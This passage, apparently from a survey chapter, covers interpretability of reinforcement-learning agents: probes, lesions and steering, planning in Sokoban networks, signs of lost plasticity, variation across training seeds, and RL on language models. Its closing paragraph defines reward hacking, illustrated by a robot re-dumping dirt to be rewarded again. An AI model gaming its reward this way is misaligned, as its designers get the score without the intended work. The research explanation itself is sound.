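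Interventions at successive checkpoints are more informative. Park, Okawa and Lee (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, altered the internal activity of generative models during training on artificial data. The altered models could manipulate a concept before ordinary prompts could get them to do so. This evidence that the ability came before its normal expression comes from the model's own output, so it does not depend on a probe.

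Xun tried something similar with Pythia by pushing the hidden activity in the direction that the probe used to read the answer. Although the information was readable all along, in 43 of 48 combinations of model and checkpoint this changed the model's preference for the right answer no more than pushing in a random direction did. The models may still have used the information, because later layers may have picked it up from a different direction.

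## When encoded information is used, and when that amounts to planning

Suppose the cleaning robot's network contains a unit whose activity always equals the robot's distance along the corridor in metres. The unit receives signals from the rest of the network but sends none. A probe could locate the robot perfectly from this unit, but removing the unit would not change the robot's behaviour, so the network encodes the distance without using it.

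Training on reward alone is unlikely to produce a unit that encodes information without affecting any action, because such a unit cannot affect the reward either. An auxiliary objective could produce one. In the standard forager from ForageWorld, one set of output weights estimates the agent's position and another selects its actions, and both use the same hidden state as input. Training could therefore make the hidden state encode position accurately even if that information affects only the position estimate.

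### Lesions and steering

To find out whether a network uses some information, researchers change its hidden activity and watch what the agent does. They can lesion the network, which removes part of the activity, usually by holding some units at zero, or steer it by changing the activity to encode a chosen value. Suppose the robot is 3 metres along the corridor and the charger is at 10 metres. If researchers change the activity so that the probe reads 8, a robot that relies on this information should stop after another 2 metres, well short of the charger.

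Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, steer with the smallest change that gives the probe the desired reading. If the probe computes p·h from the hidden state h, and the desired reading is α, the new hidden state is

h′ = h + p(α − p·h) / ‖p‖²

With p = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (1, 3), the probe's output is 3. Adding 5 × (0.6, 0.8) to h raises the output to 8 and gives h′ = (4, 7).

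Lesioning a unit can mislead whether or not it harms the robot's performance. If two units track the distance and the robot stops when either reaches 10, removing one of them changes nothing, although the robot uses both. A harmless lesion is therefore weak evidence that a unit doesn't matter. If a unit's activity normally stays between 5 and 6, setting it to zero puts the network in a state that never occurred in training. The robot may then drive in circles because of the unusual activity, not because it has lost track of the distance. Replacing the activity with its average value, or with a value from another episode, reduces this problem, as does comparing the result with the effect of a random change of the same size.

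Lesion results can be hard to interpret, as an early study shows. In *How Do You Act?*, Meyes, Schneider and Meisen (2020) trained agents on three control tasks: swinging up a pendulum, swinging up a pole on a moving cart, and balancing a pole on a cart. Each policy network had 400 units in its first layer and 300 in its second. They held blocks of neighbouring units at zero for a whole episode and measured the return.

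Removing 30% of the first layer had no effect on balancing but usually reduced the return in the two swing-up tasks, though some lesions increased it. Meyes and colleagues suggest that harmless lesions hit redundant or unused units, and that helpful ones removed units with competing roles. They also suggest that the first layer holds the knowledge of how to swing up and the second how to control the cart, since second-layer lesions did the most damage in the two tasks with a cart. As with the *Donkey Kong* transistors, there is another possible explanation. Balancing may need fewer first-layer units than swinging up does, in which case damage to that layer would produce the same pattern without any unit being specialised for swinging up.

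### Three conditions for planning

A robot could use its position without planning anything, for example by stopping whenever the distance reaches 10. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas Bush, Stephen Chung and colleagues (2025) say that an agent plans if it meets three conditions:

1. It forms plans, meaning sequences of possible future actions.
2. It evaluates them by predicting their consequences.
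3. The plans influence what it does.

This definition requires only that the agent predict consequences in some way. Most definitions in reinforcement learning also require an explicit model of the environment, which would exclude model-free agents.

A robot that drives towards any dirt in view does not plan. A robot that follows a route stored at the factory has a plan and acts on it, but it does not evaluate routes, so it will drive into a closed door. A robot could also work out a good route and then ignore it. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) describes something like this in language models, which wrote out lines of play several moves deep but did not act on the deeper part of that search.

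In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that Leela Chess Zero's network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines of play, though this varies greatly with the position. But according to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, learned preferences for certain moves can override the look-ahead. Evidence that a network looks ahead therefore does not show that looking ahead determines its move.

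### Two concepts on a Sokoban board

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Bush and colleagues studied a DRC agent, which has three recurrent layers. It runs through these layers three times before each move, and each pass is called a tick. Every layer keeps 32 numbers for each square of the 8 × 8 board. The agent sees the whole board, so it needs its memory mainly for computation. After 250 million steps of training, it solved 97.3% of new levels.

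The team guessed that such an agent would plan square by square, and probed for two concepts:

- **Agent approach direction:** the direction from which the agent will next step onto this square, or "never".
- **Box push direction:** the direction in which the agent will next push a box off this square, or "never".

Suppose the agent is going to push a box two squares to the right and then up onto a target. The box's square and the next one get the label "right", the corner square gets "up" and the target gets "never". The labels depend on what the agent goes on to do, so the team could assign them only after the episode ended.

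Each probe read the 32 numbers for one square. The baseline probe read the contents of the same square on the board. Most squares are "never", so the team scored the probes by macro F1, which averages over the five labels and gives each the same weight. The F1 for one label is 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of the probe's uses of the label that are right and R is the share of true cases that it finds. Averaging the published scores for each label gives:

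| Concept | Board square | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent approach direction | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Box push direction | 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

The baseline is easy to beat because the contents of one square don't show where a box is going. When the probes read a 3 × 3 patch instead, the baseline for boxes doubled to 0.52, while the score from layer 2 rose only from 0.93 to 0.95. The agent therefore stores most of its information about a square at that square. An untrained network would have been a stricter control.

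The team also tested whether the agent stores a list of its next ten moves. Probes for these moves read the whole layer and had 64 times as many parameters, but did only slightly better than the same probes on the raw board. The method can therefore provide evidence against a hypothesis about how an agent plans, as well as for it.

### Plans that improve with time

To test whether the agent develops its plans, Bush and colleagues made it stand still for the first five steps of each of 1,000 episodes, giving it 15 extra ticks with nothing new to observe. They decoded both concepts after every tick, and the probes' predictions of what the agent would later do became steadily more accurate.

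This score measures agreement with the agent's later behaviour, not the quality of the plan, so it would rise in the same way if the network drifted towards a bad plan and then stuck to it. The team got better evidence from a behavioural test. They built levels with a corridor that has a box and a target at its far end, and another target at its entrance with a box right beside it. Pushing that box straight onto its target looks attractive but seals the corridor. The agent solved at least half of the levels without extra time when the corridor was two squares long, but needed three extra steps to do so when it was 14 squares long. That fits a search that starts at the far end and takes longer to work back to the entrance of a longer corridor.

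The decoded plans fit this account too. In the longest corridors, the agent's planned path grew backwards from the far box. When the path reached the entrance, the agent dropped the plan to seal the corridor and instead planned to push the nearer box out of the way. In other levels, routes grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets at the same time, which computer scientists call bidirectional search.

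The evidence for evaluation consists mostly of examples like these, which the team chose. The agent found another route in all five published examples where a wall appeared across its planned route, but it changed its plan in only three of the five where a wall disappeared and opened a shortcut. Bush and colleagues suggest that the agent may treat some routes as finished and stop looking for better ones.

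### Steering the agent onto a longer route

For the third condition, the team built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or long route. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. The team then added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route, and its vector for the appropriate direction to the first square of the long route. An intervention succeeded only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, the team added random vectors of similar size.

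| Success rate | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, probe vectors | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe vectors | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random vectors, used as a control, succeeded about 30% of the time in five of the six comparisons, and results varied widely from one set of random vectors to the next. Disturbing the activity along the short route may be enough to turn the agent away from it. The 56.2% success rate for boxes in layer 1 is therefore much weaker evidence than it looks, while the 80.6% in layer 3 is strong evidence.

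The table also shows that steering doesn't always work best in the layer where probes are most accurate. Probes for box pushes were most accurate in layer 2, but steering boxes worked best in layer 3.

The strength of the vectors also mattered. Weak vectors had little effect, and overly strong ones succeeded less often than moderate ones. The team attributes this drop to activity unlike anything the network normally produces.

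A further test is more convincing because it improved the agent's performance, which is harder than worsening it. The team used 200 corridor levels that the agent could not solve without extra time. Adding the vector for "the agent will step onto the entrance" let the agent solve levels that it otherwise failed, by supplying the conclusion it would have reached with more time. When the team changed only the plan for the box, however, steering in layer 2 did no better than random vectors.

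### Planning over the course of training

Bush and colleagues also saved a checkpoint every million training steps for the first 50 million. At each checkpoint, they trained new probes and ran the agent on 1,000 medium-difficulty levels, with and without five steps to think. The probe scores rose with the number of extra levels the agent solved when it had time to think.

A reward curve could not have shown this, because it rises when the agent solves more levels, and the agent might do so through better habits, such as never pushing a box into a corner. The extra levels solved with thinking time must come from the additional computation, since the weights and puzzles are the same with and without it. The probe scores then suggest what that computation works on.

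The correlation is still weak evidence by itself, because all 50 checkpoints come from one run, and any two measures that improve with training will correlate. The labels also describe the agent's own future behaviour. Early in training, the agent wanders and is hard to predict even with a good probe, so some of the rise in probe scores may reflect steadier behaviour rather than better plans.

Another of the team's measures partly avoids this problem because it compares each checkpoint with itself. They calculated how much the decoded plan improved between the first and the fifteenth extra tick, and this gain also tracked the number of extra levels solved. Steering the agent at every checkpoint would be a better test. If the representations produce the benefit from thinking, steering should start to work at about the time the benefit appears, and it should start later in seeds where the benefit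 appears later.

The two measures may also diverge later in training. In a similar agent, Taufeeque and colleagues found that most of the benefit from thinking time appeared within the first 70 million steps. The benefit grew slightly until about 200 million steps, then levelled off on hard levels and slowly declined on medium ones, perhaps because the agent had learned when to take time by itself. A checkpoint that benefits less from extra time may therefore be the better planner.

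### Walking in circles to gain time

Taufeeque and colleagues found that their agent sometimes walked in a loop back to where it started without touching a box. These loops seem to give the agent time to plan, though each step reduces its reward. Most began in the first five steps of a level, when the decoded plan was still poor, and the plan improved about 60% faster per step during loops than at comparable moments outside them. Making the agent stand still for the first six steps of a level removed about 75% of the early loops.

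The team also replaced individual loops with the same number of stationary steps. In at least 60% of levels, the agent then made the same moves as before for at least 30 steps. So the agent benefited from the extra time, and the walking itself was mostly unnecessary. The probes alone would not have explained the loops, which look like wasted steps when judged only by reward.

### Having a plan and searching for one

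Researchers agree that these agents have plans and act on them, but disagree about whether the agents search. Taufeeque and colleagues define search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value. They found no representation of a plan's value and no sign that the agent held several plans at once. The benefit from thinking time was also unrelated to the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, examined to solve the level. They concluded, with low confidence, that the agent improves a single plan using rules of thumb.

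Their steering results were more mixed than those of Bush and colleagues. They tested on hard levels from a standard collection and changed the activity at one square at a time:

| What the probe predicts | F1 | Average steering success | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of box pushes | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent's moves | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
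| Next target | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

For box directions, the best-case figure counts a success if the team could redirect the box in any of the three other directions without an obvious dead end. The probe for the next box is more accurate than the probe for the agent's moves, but neither steers the agent well. These low success rates do not prove that the agent ignores the information, because the rest of the board still held the old plan and could have overridden the change.

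A year later, in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined the weights directly. Each of the network's three layers has 32 channels, and each channel holds one number for every square. In 59 of the 96 channels, high activity at a square meant that a box or the agent would later move from there in a particular direction. The team erased what these channels carried over from earlier steps and let the network recompute them from the current board, which kept the activity closer to normal than setting it to zero would have. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, while erasing a random 37 of the 59 lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased does not fully explain the difference.

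From the weights, the team worked out how the network builds a route:

1. The board activates a few squares next to each box and target.
2. Weights between neighbouring squares extend these into paths, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity. The same weights carry it back along the path and erase the part that leads nowhere.
4. Where two directions compete at a square, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

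In a level with two equally good routes, both were active at first, but one soon suppressed the other. When the team removed the weights between the two directions, both routes stayed active. This is evidence of competing plans, which the 2024 study had not found.

It also supports the claim that the agent evaluates plans, since a route into a wall loses activity because of where it leads. But the activity does not measure how much reward a route would earn. The agent usually prefers a shorter route because the route's two ends meet sooner, and the team used this to make the agent choose the longer of two routes. This is probably planning by Bush and colleagues' definition. It is a borderline case under the stricter definition of search, which requires choosing the plan with the highest predicted value. The 2025 study goes further and calls the agent a mesa-optimizer, a trained network that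 pursues a goal by internal optimisation. That depends on accepting the activity as a kind of value, although the study acknowledges that the activity does not reflect the penalty for each step.

Steering the agent with the channels also worked better than steering it with probes. Success rose from 20.7% to 53.2% for the agent's own moves and from 82.5% to 86.3% for boxes. The team attributes this to the probes having also given weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan. A probe can therefore score low on steering because it found the wrong direction, even if the network does use the information.

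Adrià Garriga-Alonso is an author of all three Sokoban studies, so they are not fully independent, but the main features of the mechanism also appeared in four other training runs. As another kind of check, *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) gave a group of AI agents the research question and a trained Sokoban network, but no web access. On average, the group reproduced 8.3 of the 11 findings of Bush and colleagues. It did best on the probing results and worse on interventions, and missed the bidirectional search. Chung also co-authored the Bush study, and the models may have seen that paper in training. But other research systems built on the same models recovered less than a fifth of the findings, so memory of the paper probably doesn't fully explain the result.

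It is less clear how far the result extends beyond Sokoban. DRC stores its activity in a grid that matches the board, which suits this kind of planning. Bush and colleagues found preliminary signs of planning in a network without recurrence and in a simplified version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether an ordinary agent in an ordinary environment can learn to plan.

### Does the forager plan?

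Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe their forager's behaviour as planning-like. They treat the ability to decode its future position as evidence of how far ahead it plans. The three conditions are a good way to assess that interpretation.

If an agent is planning, its neural activity should predict where it will go, but the same can be true if it is following a habit. If the robot always drives from the kitchen to the charger through the hallway, anyone who knows it has just left the kitchen can predict where it will be in a minute. The forager meets a new arena in every episode, so it can't have learned a fixed route in training, but it could settle into one within an episode.

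The forager's present position already gives a rough idea of where it will be soon, so a decoder may be able to predict its future position even if the forager has no habit or plan. Evidence of a plan would have to come from predicting its upcoming movement. The decoders for position relative to the forager tried to do this and did no better than chance, though if the team measured direction relative to the way the forager was facing, a linear decoder might have failed for that reason alone. The other decoders reached about as far into the past as into the future, as expected if they were reading the present position. So there is good evidence that the forager keeps track of where it is, but little that it forms plans.

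The evidence on evaluation is indirect. The agents' choice of patch depended on how many cows they had seen there and how often they had met predators. An agent that predicts what will happen on each trip would choose this way, but so would one that keeps a running score for each patch and goes to the highest-scoring one, without predicting anything.

The evidence that plans guide the agent comes from decoding and behaviour, not from interventions. In the main study, agents trained without the position objective moved in much the same way as the standard agents, even though their position could not be decoded. This makes it doubtful that the decoded position drives most of the standard agents' movements, although it may help in large arenas.

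An experiment could distinguish planning from habit by blocking an agent's usual route to food. The agent would first find a patch of food and return to it several times through the same gap in a stone wall. The experimenter would then close the gap, let the agent see this while it was on its way somewhere else, and wait until it was hungry. An agent following a habit would set off for the gap as before. If the agent plans, the future positions decoded from its neural activity should follow a detour before it takes the first step, and they should be more accurate than predictions based on its current position, heading and recent path.

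The agent might still have learned a simple rule for closed gaps, so the experimenter should also test whether changing its hidden activity changes its route. She could build an arena with two equally good detours and alter the activity so that the decoder's output switches to the detour the agent was not going to take. If the agent then takes that detour, and random changes of the same size don't have this effect, the decoded route guides its behaviour. If it still takes its original detour, the decoder has probably found information the agent encodes but does not use to choose its route.

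## Changes inside the network that leave reward unchanged

Suppose two cleaning robots each remove 40 patches of dirt per episode, and then their owner moves to a new flat. One robot learns the new layout in 1,000 episodes, while the other needs 10,000. The slower robot has lost plasticity, meaning it has become worse at learning new things, but its reward curve in the old flat might not have shown this.

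*AltNet* (2025) defines loss of plasticity by comparison with a fresh network. An analyst can train a checkpoint and a newly initialised network on the same new task, with the same number of updates, and see which improves more. The comparison can miss a loss of plasticity when skills the checkpoint has already learned help it on the new task. For example, a robot that already knows how to steer has a head start when it is trained to clean a new flat.

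Some hidden changes are harmless or even useful. For example, Elliott and colleagues inferred from a falling learning coefficient that the network became simpler after its policy had settled. Researchers have therefore looked for signs inside the network that distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones.

### Dormant units

Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed counting the units that have almost stopped responding. They score each unit by its mean absolute activity over a batch of inputs, divided by the average for its layer:

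sᵢ = mean |hᵢ| / layer average of mean |h|

A unit is dormant if its score is at or below a threshold τ. In a layer of four units with mean activities of 0.01, 0.5, 1.0 and 2.49, the average is 1, so each unit's score equals its activity. With τ = 0.025, only the first unit is dormant, which is 25% of the layer. With τ = 0, only units that never respond count as dormant, so this layer has none.

The score is relative, so if all four activities fell to a tenth of their values, every score would stay the same. The score also depends on the inputs, so a unit that responds only to carpets will look dormant in a batch recorded on hard floors.

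Sokar and colleagues mainly studied DQN, an algorithm that learns to estimate the return from each possible action, on Atari video games. The share of dormant units rose steadily during training. To find out why, they trained an image classifier once with fixed labels and once with labels they reshuffled from time to time. Dormancy fell with fixed labels and jumped at each reshuffle. DQN resembles the second case, because it computes its training targets partly from its own changing estimates. When they trained agents on a fixed set of recorded games, dormancy still rose, but it fell once they held the targets fixed as well.

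The team then removed units as they became dormant, and the agents' performance did not change. A network can therefore lose working units without an immediate drop in reward. To test for later effects, the team took an agent trained with four times the usual number of updates per step and trained it to imitate a better agent's network. It got worse as this training went on, while a fresh network kept improving. The old network had clearly lost plasticity, but it differed from the fresh one in many ways besides its dormant units, so this comparison does not show that they caused the loss.

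Their remedy, ReDo, regularly gives each dormant unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, which hardly changes the network's output. Across 17 games, DQN normally got worse with more updates per step, and ReDo prevented this. Recycling random units or the most active ones instead made performance collapse, so the dormant units are the expendable ones. But dormancy rose across the algorithms and environments the team tried, so a rise alone would not reliably warn of a fall in return. The team did not test whether dormancy rose before return fell.

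### Feature rank and the collapse of PPO agents

Units can also be active but redundant. The feature rank measures how many independent directions the activity of the last hidden layer uses. Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024), in *No Representation, No Trust*, record this activity for a batch of observations and compute its singular values σ, whose squares measure the strength of each direction. The rank is the smallest k for which

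(σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / (σ₁² + … + σ_D²) > 0.99

where D is the number of units. If the squares are 90, 8, 1.5 and 0.5, the first two directions account for 98% of the total and the first three for 99.5%, so the rank is 3. At a rank of 1, the features for a kitchen and a hallway differ in little but size, and the output layer has almost nothing with which to tell them apart. Other studies use the effective rank, which is the exponential of the entropy of the singular values' shares. Two equally strong directions give an effective rank of 2. The two definitions often move together but give different numbers.

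Moalla and colleagues trained PPO agents to play six Atari games and control four simulated bodies, with five seeds per setting. PPO makes several passes over each batch of experience, and the team increased the number of passes to speed up any deterioration. The policy network's rank declined in five of the six games, and performance eventually collapsed in three games.

One study measured plasticity by training checkpoints of the agent's network to reproduce the outputs of a randomly initialised network, using a fixed number of updates. Nothing the agent has learned about the game should help it match these arbitrary targets, so later checkpoints shouldn't have a head start. The error remaining after those updates rose over the course of the agent's training, with a sharp increase around the collapse in rank.

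After a collapse, almost all units in the last layer had stopped responding, and the policy gave nearly equal probability to every action, regardless of the observation. Its entropy was therefore high, so someone who tracked only entropy might have concluded that the agent was exploring.

PPO limits how much the policy can change, but it applies the limit to each observation separately, so it can fail to prevent such a disaster. Suppose a robot chooses between two actions, and its last layer has a single working unit, with an activity of 1 in the hallway and 3 in the kitchen. The robot drives forward with a probability of 0.5 in both rooms, and the limit allows a rise of 20%, to 0.6. Updates from the hallway raise the probability there to 0.55, within the limit. Because the rooms share the unit, the same change raises the probability in the kitchen past the limit, to 0.65, although no update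 came from the kitchen.

To test whether the representation contributes to the collapse, the team penalised large changes in the last layer's inputs between successive policies. The representation's rank rose, fewer units died, and performance no longer collapsed in the two games where they report this most clearly. This is good evidence that the representation plays a causal role, at least near the point of collapse.

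Rank worked less well as an early warning. Its sharp fall coincided with the fall in return. Its slower decline began sooner, but at least two of the five games that showed this decline had no collapse during the experiment. The critic's rank usually deteriorated only after performance had fallen. A low rank can even accompany better play. When the policy and the critic shared their hidden layers, the highest ranks fell, yet agents often did better in games with frequent rewards. In Atari, problems seemed to start at single-digit ranks.

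### How often the alarms are right

In *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tried to predict divergence, in which the critic's estimates of return grow out of control, and counted the hits and false alarms. Their 612 runs mostly used Soft Actor-Critic, an algorithm that learns from stored experience, with unusually large critics and many updates per step. A guard stopped any run whose critic error or value estimates passed a fixed limit.

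In 64 runs with a simulated walker, 31 diverged within 80,000 steps. The table gives the results of five stopping rules applied at step 15,000, at least 18,000 steps before any run diverged:

| Rule | Diverging runs caught, of 31 | False alarms, of 33 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast growth of value estimates | 22 | 6 |
| Large fall in effective rank | 20 | 5 |
| Many dormant units | 1 | 4 |
| Low return | 6 | 2 |
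| Return below the median of other runs | 16 | 16 |

Dormancy was useless for predicting divergence here, and return was not much better. Rank predicted it nearly as well as value growth but gave no earlier warning. In 24 runs that the team recorded more often, the value estimates left their normal range about 6,300 steps before the guard was triggered. Rank did so in only 14 of those runs, typically about 500 steps after the value estimates. Some of the false alarms may have been runs that were slow to diverge, since the value estimates were still growing in 30 of the 33 runs that had not diverged.

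However, these are warnings of a broken critic, not a worse policy. Return rarely collapsed within 80,000 steps, and value growth did not predict which runs' return fell by more than half.

With a simulated cheetah, more than three quarters of the critic's units were dormant, yet at the highest update rate the median return rose from about 25 in the middle of training to 426 at 60,000 steps. No run diverged, so an alarm that used dormancy to predict divergence would have been false every time. Dormancy might still have been a sign that the agents were learning more slowly than they could have. With periodic resets of the critics, the median return at the end was 1,229, compared with 506 for the same six seeds without resets.

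It is also a mistake to trust a network because it looks healthy. Adding layer normalisation, which keeps each layer's activity on a standard scale, left the walker's critic with almost no dormant units and a high rank. None of the 32 runs with normalisation diverged, compared with 17 of 32 without it. But in the 15 pairs where neither version diverged, the agents with normalisation earned about a third as much reward as those without it.

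### What other recent work confirms and revises

There is good evidence that agents lose plasticity. *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found rising dormancy and shrinking learning signals in large, fully connected critics, but not in large critics with most connections removed. Resets helped the fully connected critics and had no effect on the sparse ones, as expected if only the fully connected critics had lost plasticity. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the greatest loss occurs very early in training. It also found that plasticity loss tends to reduce performance gradually, while unstable value estimates ruin it, which supports treating the two separately, as Bu and colleagues do. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco,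 D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) found that, in PPO agents with continuous actions, how random the policy is affects how much plasticity the agent loses.

The case for dormant units as the main sign of a lost ability to learn has weakened. *Measure gradients, not activations!* (2025) found that in BRO-net, a newer design with layer normalisation, low activity does not identify the units that have stopped learning, and ReDo does not restore the agent's ability to learn. The paper proposes measuring the learning signal that reaches each unit instead. *Stagnant Neuron* (2026) found that several repair methods for teams of agents worked better when they targeted "stagnant" units rather than dormant ones.

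Studies outside reinforcement learning have similar findings. In *Load Balancing Neurons* (2026), image classifiers that learned classes in sequence ended with 62% of their units dormant when trained with ReDo, a method designed to reduce dormancy, compared with 50% without it. ReDo may therefore not reduce dormancy outside reinforcement learning. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) found that dormant units accumulated as language models lost plasticity, but the timing of the two did not match. The average size of the weights, another common sign of plasticity loss, kept growing while performance on new tasks was still improving. According to *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning with Adaptive Linearity Injection* (2025), weights grow whether or not a network loses plasticity.

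The link between low feature rank and poor learning has been supported only in the extreme case. Clare Lyle's thesis, *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022), concluded that a complete collapse in rank seems to stop learning, but that the relationship is complicated in milder cases. *DR3* (2021) had already reported a counterexample, in which a change to one algorithm lowered its rank and improved its performance. In *Mind the Phase* (2026), Tommaselli, Godoy and colleagues trained walking robots with PPO and found that doubling the number of passes over each batch raised the rank, by roughly 25% in one family of networks, without improving the reward for walking. Moalla and colleagues had found that extra passes lowered the rank. An analyst who sees the rank change in either direction therefore needs a separate test of whether the agent can still learn.

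### Many networks trained on one task

Two equally healthy networks can earn the same reward and still work differently. The most systematic evidence comes from small recurrent networks, which researchers can train by the hundred, using supervised learning rather than reward.

Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks*, trained 400 networks on each of three tasks. In one, the network receives two pulses, "ready" and "set", between 20 and 50 time steps apart. It then has to produce a "go" pulse after waiting for the same interval again. Networks with the same training settings and similar performance did this in different ways:

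- In one example, the activity circles until "set" arrives, then moves to a different region to time the second interval.
- In another, "ready" starts a countdown from the longest interval in training. "Set" moves the activity to an earlier point on the same path, which always ends in "go".

The team then tested intervals outside the training range. If "set" comes too late, the countdown runs out and the second network produces "go" before "set" arrives. This failure follows from the mechanism, but the network's output on trials within the training range could not have revealed it.

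Turner and colleagues sorted all 400 networks by simulating each one for much longer than a normal trial and reducing its activity to a small diagram of states and transitions. Each task produced only a few different diagrams. A classifier could partly predict a network's type from its activity on ordinary trials, so recordings can give some idea of how a network will behave in new conditions.

An earlier and larger study found much less variety. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, trained 2,880 networks per task, covering 96 combinations of design and settings with 30 seeds each. One task was to remember the latest value, +1 or −1, on each of three channels. Networks of every design typically solved it with eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of values. However,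 the geometry of the activity varied with the design. By one common measure of similarity, a trained network could resemble an untrained network of the same design more than a trained network of another design.

Turner and colleagues attribute the disagreement to their choice of tasks and their use of unexpected inputs. The task clearly matters. In *Exploring weight initialization, diversity of solutions, and degradation in recurrent neural networks* (2019), networks used either fixed points or oscillations to compute a logical AND, but all learned to produce an oscillation in the same way. The analysis can also hide variety. For the memory task, Maheswaranathan and colleagues discarded networks with an unusual number of fixed points before comparing the rest. Fewer than 10% of the networks were discarded, but these were the most likely to work differently.

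Agreement between seeds also does not prove that a task has only one solution. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) trained networks one after another and penalised each for activity that resembled its predecessors'. The resulting networks held information in constantly changing activity instead of at fixed points, and some did better than ordinarily trained networks under difficult new conditions. Ordinary training evidently favours some solutions over others that work as well or better.

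### How many agents are enough

Suppose one training run in five produces a robot that counts doors, and the others produce robots that track distance. An analyst who trains five robots has a 33% chance of getting no door-counters (0.8⁵). If all five track distance, she can conclude with 95% confidence only that at most 45% of runs would produce something else (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). If she trains 30 robots and they all track distance, that upper limit falls to about 10%.

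The ForageWorld regression covered only five agents, and the Sokoban checkpoints came from one run. One agent is enough to show that a mechanism can arise, but showing that training usually produces it requires many agents, rather than more episodes from the same one.

*Why2Speak* (2026) shows that a single run can mislead. It trained models by reinforcement learning and measured how strongly their behaviour depended on their reasoning. Three seeds trained with a reward for accuracy gave effects of 0.046, −0.070 and 0.110. Each was statistically significant within its own run, so an analyst with only the second seed would have been confident of an effect in the wrong direction. The effects differed more between runs than between the two reward objectives the study compared.

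Averaging internal measures over seeds can hide such differences, as averaging reward does, so it is better to sort the agents by mechanism first and then report how many fall into each group. For example, the networks in *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) produced the same rhythms with several internal structures, but the relative independence of the units behind the slowest rhythm varied little between runs. Distinguishing this shared feature from accidental ones required repeated training.

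### Behavioural measures that find the difference

Measuring behaviour that the reward curve leaves out is often the quickest way to find a hidden difference. In Tommaselli and colleagues' work on walking robots, two families of networks earned comparable returns, but one made the joints shake up to twice as much, both in simulation and on a physical four-legged robot. The team measured shaking as the share of joint movement faster than 10 cycles per second.

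The two families also differed inside their networks. The Jacobian is the matrix that describes how small changes in the observation alter the action. Its effective rank over all states was nearly identical in the two families, at 9.77 and 9.85. Within the smoother family, however, the rank differed by 1.36 between moments with most feet in the air and moments with most feet on the ground, compared with only 0.11 in the other family. This may help explain the shaking, but the families differed in several design features at once, and extra training passes produced a similar difference between air and ground moments in the less smooth family. Someone choosing a robot to buy can rely on the joint measurements alone.

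Behaviour can also give early warning. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that, in a language model trained to search for information, the number of search steps per episode became erratic about 15 training steps before the reward fell. The paper suggests raising an alarm when the number of search steps reaches one and a half times its usual level. The evidence comes from a handful of runs, so the rate of false alarms is unknown.

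Measuring plasticity requires testing how well agents learn. *MEAL* (2025), a set of tasks for teams of agents, repeats earlier tasks and compares how much reward the agents collect while learning and the final level they reach each time. If a robot levelled off at 40 patches the first time and 30 the second, the ratio is 0.75, and a ratio below 1 indicates a loss of plasticity. Dormancy and rank may help researchers decide when to run such a test, but they cannot replace it.

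Pruning hardly affected the foragers in ForageWorld, so they probably did not need the lost weights for the task they had already learned. Researchers could use the same test to find out whether those weights matter for learning a new task, by training pruned foragers, unpruned foragers and fresh networks in a world with a new kind of food.

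## Language models trained by reinforcement learning

Nearly all the agents discussed so far began with random weights, so everything their networks encoded came from the training under study. A language model learns to predict a vast amount of text before reinforcement learning starts, so it can already write code and imitate a villain. Reinforcement learning may change only how often it does either. The natural baseline is therefore the checkpoint from just before reinforcement learning, rather than an untrained network.

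The rest of the approach applies to language models unchanged. The model writes its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token is an action, and the text so far is the observation. The reward often comes at the end, for example 1 if a program passes its tests and 0 if it fails. Analysts study behaviour through transcripts and test scores, and hidden activity through the vector the model computes for each token at each layer. Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, has 36 layers with 2,048 numbers per vector, so a response of 1,000 tokens yields about 74 million numbers.

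### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning reward in a way its designer did not intend. A cleaning robot that earns a reward of 1 for each patch of dirt it cleans up could empty its dustbin onto the floor and clean up the same dirt again. Reward hacking exploits a fault in the reward itself, whereas goal misgeneralisation can occur even when the reward is correct.

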